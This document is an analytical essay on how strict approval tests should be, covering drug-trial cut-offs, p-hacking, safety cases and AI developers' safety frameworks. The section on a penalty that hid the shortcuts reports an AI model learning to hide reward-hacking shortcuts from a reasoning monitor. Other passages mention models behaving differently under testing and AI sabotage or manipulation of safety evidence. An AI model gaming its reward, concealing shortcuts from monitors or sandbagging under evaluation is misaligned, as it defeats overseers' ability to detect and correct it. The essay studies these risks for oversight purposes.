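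This argument supports a strict test, but only up to a point. In Tetenov's model, the loosest cut-off that deters a company with a useless drug is the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. For an average phase III trial, the large kind that companies run before seeking approval, this is about 15%. The FDA's usual 2.5% is six times as strict. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021), which restates Tetenov's results, explains that efficient rules set the cut-off exactly at this break-even point. A stricter cut-off would reject more good drugs without deterring anyone else, since the companies that know their drugs are useless are already deterred.

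A 2.5% cut-off may be too loose for an unusually profitable drug. A company could expect to profit from testing a useless drug if approval were worth more than 40 times the cost of the trial, and Bates and colleagues think that some FDA pathways can be exploited this way where profits are high. The FDA's move to a single trial lowers that threshold. Under the old default of two successful trials, a company that ran the second only after passing the first would have needed approval to be worth about 1,640 times the cost of one trial. The earlier comparison of one trial with two assumed that companies would test the same 100 drugs under either rule. If they test more useless drugs under the easier rule, the confirmatory evidence will have to screen out more false positives.

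The models assume that companies know a lot about their own drugs, but most are unsure. If a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $100 million and the cut-off is 5%, a company can expect to profit from the trial if it thinks its drug has more than about a 1 in 15 chance of working. The cut-off therefore deters only companies that think their drugs are very unlikely to work. Companies that dislike risk are easier to deter, but Bates and colleagues point out that some companies with working drugs may then be deterred too. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) develops this part of the theory, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to adaptive experiments.

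A company can also respond by changing the size of its trial. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds that loosening the cut-off can make a drug less likely to pass. If costs rise steeply with trial size, the company may collect less evidence when the standard is easier. In that case, a regulator that loosens the test to reduce false rejections could end up with more of them.

Bates and colleagues propose replacing the single pass mark with a contract that limits a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence. The contract deters useless drugs as long as the average limit for a useless drug is no higher than the cost of the trial. In the $10 million example, a result that clears the 5% cut-off but not the 0.5% one could allow a profit of up to $100 million, and a result that clears both could allow up to $1 billion. A useless drug has a 4.5% chance of the weaker result and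 a 0.5% chance of the stronger one, so it earns at most $9.5 million on average, which is less than the trial costs. A working drug has a 46% chance of the higher limit and a 34% chance of the lower one. Under the 0.5% cut-off alone, that 34% would be false rejections.

Deterrence probably works less well for AI models. Developers have already paid for training when they test a model, and the tests are cheap by comparison. If testing costs $5 million and a release is worth $5 billion, the cut-off must let a dangerous model pass no more than 0.1% of the time to deter its developer. A developer whose model fails can usually add safeguards and try again, so it loses little by taking the test.

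### How much evasion a strict test can stand

In the model by Bates and colleagues, a strict cut-off discourages hopeless applications. The company decides whether to run a trial but cannot secretly influence the result, so the model does not show what happens when an applicant can cheat.

In the earlier example of 80 good systems and 20 bad ones, the mild test rejects 18 of the bad systems and the strict test rejects 19.9 on average. Now suppose that some of those rejected systems pass instead because their makers game the test.

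| Share of rejected bad systems that evade the test | Bad systems accepted, mild test | Bad systems accepted, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 40% | 9.2 | 8.1 |

If bad systems evade both tests at the same rate, the strict test always accepts fewer of them than the mild one, though the gap narrows as that rate rises. If makers game only the strict test, it accepts more bad systems than the mild one once over about 9.5% of those it would otherwise reject evade it (1.9 / 19.9). If 5% also evade the mild test, that threshold rises to about 14%.

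A strict test can stop being worthwhile well before that, because it also wrongly rejects 40 more good systems than the mild test. At a cost ratio of 30, the strict test was the better choice without gaming. If nobody games the mild test, the strict test loses that advantage once 2.8% of the bad systems it would have rejected pass by gaming it. At a cost ratio of 100, the limit is about 7.5%.

Makers of good systems may also game the test, and when they succeed, a system that would have been wrongly rejected passes. If good and bad systems evade both tests at the same rate, gaming reduces the strict test's extra false rejections and the false acceptances it prevents by the same proportion, so the break-even cost ratio stays at about 21. To argue that gaming makes strict tests pointless, a critic therefore needs to show that evasion rises with strictness or that bad systems evade more easily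 than good ones.

### Whether strictness encourages gaming

A stricter test increases the incentive to game, but mostly for people with good systems. Suppose an applicant could guarantee a pass by gaming. For the maker of a bad system, this would raise the chance of passing by 90 percentage points under the mild test, from 10% to 100%, and by 99.5 points under the strict one, so the gain is about a tenth larger under the strict test. For the maker of a good system, the gain grows sixfold, from 10 points to 60. Gaming by people with good systems does no direct harm, but it could make the tricks familiar and respectable, and so easier for everyone else to use.

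A strict test is also harder to game by some methods. A company that runs ten independent analyses of a useless drug and reports only the best has the same 22% chance of clearing a 2.5% cut-off as one that tests ten endpoints. At a 0.5% cut-off, ten analyses give it about a 5% chance, and it would need 51 to get back to 22%. Michaillat and McCloskey use this kind of reasoning in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* to derive stricter cut-offs, at which false findings would occur as often as intended even after researchers adapt to them. In their model, a regulator can make up for gaming by tightening the test, as long as it correctly predicts how researchers will respond.

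That does not help against someone who can defeat the test completely. Volkswagen's software would have worked about as well against any laboratory limit. In its 2017 guilty plea in the United States, the company admitted that supervisors turned to the software after realizing they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American limits and sell well. This is fairly direct evidence that a strict standard can prompt cheating. But most of the affected cars were in Europe, where the limit on nitrogen oxides was about four times as high, so a looser limit did not prevent the cheating.

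### P-values in registered drug trials

Drug trials allow a more systematic search for gaming, because thousands of companies and universities have had to meet the same threshold. A trial's p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the drug had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as statistically significant. That 5% covers both apparent benefit and apparent harm, so it corresponds to the 2.5% limit on falsely finding a benefit.

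*Big little lies*, a compendium of p-hacking methods, defines p-hacking as any measure that turns a nonsignificant p-value into a significant one, and notes that researchers are often not fully aware of the consequences. *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (Head, Holman and colleagues, 2015) used text-mining to find signs of p-hacking throughout the scientific literature, though its effect looked weak compared with the real effects that scientists were measuring.

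Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for the same signs in drug development. They took 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The p-values were for primary outcomes, the main measures by which a trial succeeds or fails. Some trials were phase II, usually small studies of whether a drug looks promising, and the rest were phase III, which the FDA mainly relies on.

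If companies were nudging disappointing results into significance, p-values would bunch just on the significant side of the threshold. Adda and colleagues found no such bunching in any group of sponsors, though other researchers have found it in journal articles in the life sciences, economics and business. The raw data did contain one suspicious cluster, from Colgate-Palmolive, which reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results. Adda and colleagues treated this as a reporting mistake and excluded the company, since its results alone would have produced a substantial spike.

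They then tested for a jump, where the number of results steps up at the line and stays high. A jump suggests that sponsors did not report some of the results on the other side. Industry's phase III trials had one, but it was statistically significant only for companies outside the top ten by revenue. There was no significant jump in phase II trials, or in secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval.

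Industry's phase III results also looked almost too good. Among trials run by universities, government agencies and other sponsors outside industry, about 35% of results were significant in each phase. Among industry's trials, the share rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. Much of that increase could be innocent, because companies have good reason to drop drugs that do badly in phase II. To estimate how much, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials with later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition, and calculated how likely a drug was to continue after a given phase II result.

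| Sponsor | Rise in share of significant results, phase II to III | Explained by dropping weak drugs | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 18.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 7.4 points | 18.4 points |

For the largest companies, the unexplained part was too small to be statistically significant. Smaller companies were less selective, especially after weak phase II results, but reported very favorable results in phase III. This difference held across 56 ways of dividing large companies from small ones. Adda and colleagues suggest that a small company may have more to gain from misreporting and less of a reputation to lose.

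At best, the 18.4 points are an upper estimate of gaming. The method assumes that a drug would score about as well in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. But a bigger trial can detect the same effect more clearly, so results may improve between the phases without gaming. The same should happen at the largest companies, whose results leave little unexplained, but smaller companies might expand their trials by more. The study can also miss gaming that doesn't show up in results near the threshold, such as choosing a weak comparison treatment that almost any drug would beat.

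The findings are more informative about opportunity and money than about strictness, because the 5% line was the same for everyone. Journals use that line too, so strictness cannot explain why journal articles show bunching and registered trials do not. The difference may arise partly because journal editors prefer significant results, whereas the registry accepts everything, and partly because a trial is harder to manipulate when its plan is already public. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found a significant jump at the 5% line among trials whose sponsors had not registered them in advance. Those sponsors may be less careful in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that registration prevents gaming.

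The signs of gaming in Adda and colleagues' data are concentrated where approval is at stake. A stricter test could indirectly increase the pressure to game, because if fewer drugs pass, each one that does has fewer competitors and is worth more to its maker. But a stricter test is also harder to pass, and the registry data cannot show which effect is larger.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

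AI training can tune a system to a test without anyone intending it. Developers train a model by scoring its attempts at a task and reinforcing whatever scored well. Some attempts score well through a shortcut, such as code that passes the checks without solving the problem, which developers call reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Shortcuts are often mentioned there, so it is a convenient place to look for misbehavior.

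The problem comes when the same reasoning affects the score. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone relying on that measure would have thought the penalty was working well.

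The model's actual solutions were evidence against this, because features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in them. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would still have missed more than a third of them by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

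Google also examined a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. The evidence is limited to one small run that was not part of any released model, and the software that looked for shortcuts may have misjudged some solutions. The direction of the result still makes sense, because training rewarded the model for solutions that looked clean, and leaving out a sentence is easier than solving a hard problem. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

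The case shows that a stricter test can make matters worse when it penalizes the evidence of a problem. A heavier penalty for openly discussed shortcuts would have increased the pressure to keep quiet about them. Google might have reduced the shortcuts by penalizing them directly, if it could detect them reliably in the solutions. The same problem arises with Volkswagen's cars and with drug trials, because an applicant tends to change the measurement when that is easier than changing the product.

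Models can also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. A good result may then be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use, and a developer that trains its models to do well on recognizable tests could widen the difference without knowing it. Google's report has a section on this problem in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

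### Companies that set their own pass marks

Unlike drug companies, most AI developers choose their own tests and passing scores. A developer that picks an easy test can pass without hiding evidence or retraining its model.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, offered an unusually clear example in 2025. Most frameworks describe acceptable risk in words, but xAI's gave two numbers. The measure for loss of control was a benchmark called MASK, which checks whether a model will lie when a prompt puts pressure on it to do so. A model could be released if its dishonesty rate was below one in two. For misuse, the model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries.

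A model that lied 49% of the time would therefore have passed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing harmful goals of its own. If so, a stricter pass mark would have rejected more models without being any better at finding the dangerous ones.

The protection offered by the misuse mark depends on how persistent the user is, although the mark sounds more demanding. If a model answers 4.9% of restricted queries and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Attempts at the same question are probably not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, so the real chance may be lower. An attacker who knows which wordings work would have a higher chance.

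xAI also had to apply the honesty mark to Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. It wrote that the MASK results did not raise serious concerns, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the written criterion made no exception for a model's purpose. That was a loose reading of a mark that was already easy to meet.

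xAI has rewritten its framework since then. xAI (2025) issued a version in December that it says complies with California's law on frontier AI, and xAI (2026) put a newer one into effect on June 30, so the 2025 marks are an example of a self-chosen test and should not be taken as the company's present policy. The company still assesses its own models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for instance, reports its tests for malicious use and loss of control, along with assessments of dangerous abilities under its framework.

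Publishing a number did at least let anyone see how low it was. Other companies' standards are often too vague to criticize so precisely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions, so a company can decide what its threshold means after seeing the results.

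The companies also wrote little about who would check their judgments. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. These scores rate written commitments, so a company with good checks that it doesn't describe would score badly. Outside testers can help, but their independence is limited if the developer chooses them, decides what they may see and can stop them from publishing, as Anthropic could have stopped METR.

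California's Senate Bill 53 may give developers another reason to set lenient limits. Stelling and colleagues explain that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to keep restricted answers below one in 1,000 risks a fine if its rate reaches one in 500, while a company that promises only to stay below one in 20 could reach one in 25, 20 times the first company's rate, and still comply.

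## Safety cases: making the applicant prove safety

An AI developer that picks its own test can pick an easy one. A company that submits a safety case also chooses much of its own evidence, but it doesn't get permission unless it convinces a reviewer that the evidence is good enough. Engineers have worked this way for decades in industries where one accident can kill many people, and AI companies have recently borrowed the method.

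### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system. The developer breaks this into narrower claims until each can be supported directly with evidence, then argues why the narrower claims together establish the main one. Under guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2007), evidence can include expert judgment, test results, analysis and historical records. A good case also includes the remaining doubts, because the evidence is rarely proof.

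*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump. The makers' top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. They support it with separate claims that they have dealt adequately with the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They must also define their terms. "Routine use" means following the user's guide, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. This British legal standard requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it was worth.

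If the engineers forgot a hazard, all three supporting claims could be true and the pump could still be dangerous. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) therefore calls for evidence that any such list of hazards is complete.

Hawkins traces the British practice of preparing safety cases to the Windscale nuclear reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. An act of 1965 required nuclear operators to maintain a safety case. In the 1970s engineers began to require an explicit argument linking the design and the tests to safety, and in the 1990s they began to organize the argument around claims, often drawn as a tree. Railway engineers have also prepared safety cases for many years because a European standard requires them.

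Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended combining safety cases with detailed rules. Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas for the British government after the disaster, explains in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* why rules alone would not have worked. Even similar-looking platforms usually have unique designs, and nobody could have rewritten the rules fast enough to keep up with the technology.

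### What happens to a doubtful case

An operator governed by detailed rules may go ahead once it meets them all, even if the rules overlook a hazard. Under a safety-case regime, the operator must convince the regulator that its system is safe. A regulator that is unsure refuses, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous, which makes false rejections more likely.

How strongly a safety case favors rejection depends on how much doubt the reviewer will tolerate. Suppose a reviewer of the insulin pump is 99% sure of each of the three supporting claims, apart from one unresolved doubt. The makers have not retested the software that prevents overdoses since changing it, and the reviewer sees a 5% chance that the change introduced a dangerous fault. An overdose of insulin causes low blood sugar, so the reviewer's confidence in the claim about low blood sugar falls to 0.95 × 0.99, or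 about 94%. If the three claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.94 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 92%.

| State of the case | Chance that the top claim is false | Reviewer tolerates 10% | Reviewer tolerates 5% | Reviewer tolerates 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software doubt unresolved | 7.8% | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| New tests remove the doubt | 3.0% | Accept | Accept | Reject |

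By the cost-ratio rule, these three tolerances are appropriate when a false acceptance is 9, 19 and 99 times as bad as a false rejection, respectively. The strictest reviewer would still refuse the pump after the new tests, because a 1% limit on the whole case allows each of the three claims only about a 0.3% chance of being false. The verdict also depends on the reviewer's guess about the chance of a software fault. If that guess had been 1% instead of 5%, the total doubt would have been 3.9%, and the reviewer who tolerates 5% would have accepted the pump without new tests.

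The extra work of answering a refusal can be expensive enough to end a project. A 2003 review of the British regime by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, reported suggestions that the cost of safety cases could make one or two operations uneconomic to continue. Like drugs that nobody develops, such operations may close without a regulator ever refusing them.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

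On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably overflowed during midair refueling and touched a very hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire extinguishers. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages. They fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made midair refueling a permanent feature in about 1989.

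The plane's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was in both groups. The inquiry found that the company deliberately did not disclose the scale of these gaps when it handed over its work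 in 2004.

The ministry's team and QinetiQ should have noticed the problems. But the ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable", and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that very few people at the Nimrods' home base even knew the safety case existed, though the crews and engineers there knew the planes best.

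Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This turned the safety case into paperwork for a conclusion people had already reached, much as NASA had taken reassurance from past flights before the Challenger launch. The Nimrod's record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because many of those 30 years did not involve the combination that caused the fire. The permanent refueling system was only about half as old as the record, and the air force had begun using the planes more heavily in the late 1990s. In November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which the inquiry considered a missed warning.

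The Nimrod also lacked the default that makes a safety case strict. A new platform stays shut until it has a convincing case, but the Nimrods were already flying, and they kept flying while many of their hazards were unresolved. The ministry could have restored the default by grounding the fleet, or by stopping midair refueling, until H73 was dealt with. Disrupting military operations would have been a serious drawback, but without some such consequence there was little pressure to finish the safety case.

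Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It recommended that the military write its own cases, involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and call the documents "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft were safe. Before the Nimrod safety case was finished, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that railway safety cases were becoming bureaucratic, that operators relied too much on outside consultants, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened on the ground.

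### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than careless work. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People building such an argument are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Hawkins adds that the bias is worse when a team writes the case after finishing the system, because a serious doubt would then mean an expensive redesign.

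Even supporters of safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises but consider this one credible. According to research cited in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Wilkinson replies that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each case rigorously for this reason, and that detailed rules have a similar weakness because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also disputes Leveson's statement that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Leveson gave no source for it, and Wilkinson says the published North Sea data do not support it. But the North Sea figures he cites begin in the late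 1990s, several years after the safety-case regime started, so they cannot show whether it reduced accidents either. The Vectra review found good support for the narrower claim that preparing safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, it was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically.

Bloomfield and Rushby try to counter the bias by making the search for contrary evidence part of the case. They call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, as when engineers tested only an earlier version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The developer has to look for both, and may also write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. For each defeater, the developer must then show that it is mistaken, change the system,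 or openly accept the doubt as small enough to tolerate.

They also suggest judging evidence by how well it separates a true claim from a false one. One measure they discuss, named after the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, P(e | c), with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, P(e | not c):

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

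The result runs from −1 for evidence that refutes the claim to 1 for evidence that could appear only if the claim were true. Suppose that 95% of safe pumps and 90% of dangerous ones would pass a routine inspection. Passing it scores about 0.03. If 80% of safe pumps and 20% of dangerous ones would survive a determined attempt to make them fail, surviving it scores 0.6. Passing one hard test can be stronger evidence of safety than passing many easy ones. Here, the hard test multiplies the odds that the pump is safe by 4, while ten independent routine inspections multiply them by only about 1.7.

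Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on these judgments, and words such as "low" and "high" may be enough to expose a useless test. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) summarizes their later argument that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. A reviewer should consider the positive evidence, the attempts to defeat the case and the remaining doubts.

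A search for defeaters can also go too far. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution leads developers to collect unnecessary evidence and can cause good systems to be rejected. Under their method, someone must still decide which doubts are tolerable, but the decision is recorded, so a later reader could see that somebody had knowingly accepted a hazard like H73.

### Why high confidence takes so many tests

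A long run without failures, like the Nimrod's, is persuasive only if it is long enough. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at rate p would complete it no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

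Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so the tester needs about 3/p trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

The last row matches the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years to demonstrate that rate. Kaur estimates that a tester needs 915 clean answers to clear a model of a one-in-100 harm. This is about three times the figure in the first row because Kaur required stronger evidence and compared the unsafe model with one that was half as harmful.

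The rule also produces many false rejections. Suppose a regulator requires 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times safer than required, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test. A system twice as safe as required has a 78% chance. The regulator could instead run about 4,740 trials and allow one failure, which gives the same 95% confidence. The test would then reject the ten-times-safer system only about 8% of the time, so roughly 60% more testing would prevent more than two-thirds of that system's false rejections.

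Testing of this kind is impossible for the worst disasters. Showing that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 years of operation without a failure, and the first failure would be the catastrophe. The developer has to base its argument on tests of individual parts. If a disaster requires two independent safeguards to fail together, and each fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the combined rate is below 1 in a million. Testing both safeguards takes about 6,000 trials without a failure, instead of 3 million trials of the combined system, though the confidence that both limits hold is only about 90%.

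The claim then depends mostly on the two safeguards being independent. If just 1% of the first safeguard's failures have a cause that also disables the second, such as a shared power supply, the combined failure rate is about 11 times as high. Several thousand separate tests of the two safeguards might never reveal the connection. A safety case therefore needs an argument as well as test results, and a reviewer should look hardest at the assumptions that connect them.

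Test results are even weaker evidence of safety against attackers. The 3/p rule holds only if the trials resemble real use, but someone trying to misuse an AI model searches for inputs on which its safeguards fail. A filter that stopped 3,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests may still have one weakness that an attacker can find and use every time.

### When an AI model is too weak to be dangerous

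The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. If a model is not capable enough to help anyone build a weapon, its developer doesn't have to prove that the filters work or that nobody can steal the model. The rule-outs Anthropic required in 2025 were arguments of this type.

Such inability arguments get weaker as models improve. Failing an easy task is good evidence that a model would fail a harder one, but passing the easy task does not show that it could do the harder one. A model that passes all the available tests is therefore in the grey zone. Harmless models end up there too, so relying on inability arguments leads to more and more false rejections unless someone develops harder tests.

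The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will contain a model that may be dangerous. This takes more claims than an inability argument, and each could be wrong. Suppose the inability argument had a 2% chance of being wrong, and the safeguards argument relies on three independent claims: users cannot defeat the filters, thieves cannot take the weights, and staff will notice misuse. If each claim also has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 6%. Some safeguards back each other up, which would lower the risk, but a stolen model runs without the company's filters or monitoring.

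Anthropic expects a similar progression for sabotage by AI systems. Under its July 2026 policy, the safety case can be fairly simple and rely heavily on the model's limitations while the risk is "merely plausible". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic thinks the case will probably also need restrictions on what models can access inside a company, monitoring of their actions, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive people.

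These are recommendations for the whole industry. For each dangerous ability, a developer should make a "strong argument" for a particular claim:

| What the AI can do | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
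| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | The same is true of better-funded and more skilled attackers |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings | The model will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Neither powerful states nor malicious insiders will get significant help toward a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

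In the last row, the insiders include the company's own chief executive. At that stage AI systems may also be doing much of the research behind the safety case, so Anthropic wants reviewers to consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. Such a defeater would be unusually hard to answer because it casts doubt on many pieces of evidence at once.

Nobody has defined how strong a "strong argument" must be. A reviewer who tolerates a 10% doubt and one who tolerates only 1% could reach opposite verdicts on the same case, as with the insulin pump. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee it. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether its own risk assessment is adequate. So Anthropic has adopted the structured argument, but outside certain competitive situations it has not adopted the rule that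 permission is denied when the argument is unconvincing.

The clearest public test of this reasoning on a real model is METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the weakness of the staff survey was an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. METR pointed out this weakness when Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale, whereas a North Sea operator would have had to fix its argument before starting work.

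### Borrowed terms and lower standards

Some safety engineers think AI companies should not use the term "safety case". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". They mean that developers keep the vocabulary of established safety engineering while lowering the standards behind it. They are especially concerned about military uses.

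One objection critics raise is that a traditional safety case covers a specific use in a defined setting. An insulin pump has a user's guide, but a general-purpose model may write poetry for one customer and help select military targets for another. A test of its general abilities cannot show that it is reliable enough to help select targets. The critics compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

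Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that developers have confused setting a safety target with showing that a system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework described a robustness target based on a safety case, whereas in traditional practice the target comes first and the case shows that the system meets it. They want democratic institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable, with engineers supplying the estimates. A developer that does both can choose a target its product already meets.

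Established engineering standards are more exact. Khlaaf and Myers West cite safety integrity levels, which rate how reliably a protective system works when needed. At the strictest level, the system may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Anthropic formerly promised to make an affirmative case that its models would not undermine its safety measures, but that promise included no comparable number, and neither does its newer "strong argument".

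The criticism is most convincing for models intended for weapons or power stations, which already have suitable standards. It is less helpful for deciding whether a chatbot might teach a novice to make a virus, because the harm depends on what an unknown person does with the answers, and engineers have no failure rate for that. Khlaaf and Myers West tend to treat such dangers as speculative, but leaving them out would make the safety case easier to pass.

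They also make traditional practice sound better than it is. They write that defeaters dealt with confirmation bias long ago, but Hawkins, who supports safety cases, still finds many more examples of ineffective use than of good practice. A military regulation required the Nimrod's safety case, which involved an experienced manufacturer and a paid independent adviser.

The two sides disagree less about who should decide than the accusation suggests. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a full system of third-party approval for the United States, modeled on aircraft certification. A developer would need a regulator's authorization before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list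 the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer could not sell the model without the regulator's approval.

That proposal would supply the missing default, but it would also bring back the problem of proving that a model is safe. The main obstacles identified in *Certified Safe* include writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. A regulator that imposed the default before such experiments existed could refuse safe and dangerous models alike.

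## Keeping a test strict at lower cost

A strict test does less harm when the regulator can give a doubtful system something between full approval and refusal, such as approval for a limited time or for a limited group of users. The test is also harder to weaken if outsiders judge the evidence, or if a developer can admit to a danger without ruining its business.

### Approval before the proof is complete

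Drug regulators have long used provisional approval. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can let a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on an early sign that it probably works, such as a shrinking tumor, before the company has shown that patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA grants full approval if the trial succeeds and can withdraw approval if it fails. Patients get a good drug years sooner, and a bad one should stay on sale only until the trial fails.

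Cancer drugs have the fullest record. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 1992 and 2022.

| Status in August 2024 | Number of uses | Median time from accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 102 (61%) | 3.10 years |
| Withdrawn | 31 (19%) | 3.83 years |
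| Unresolved | 34 (20%) | |

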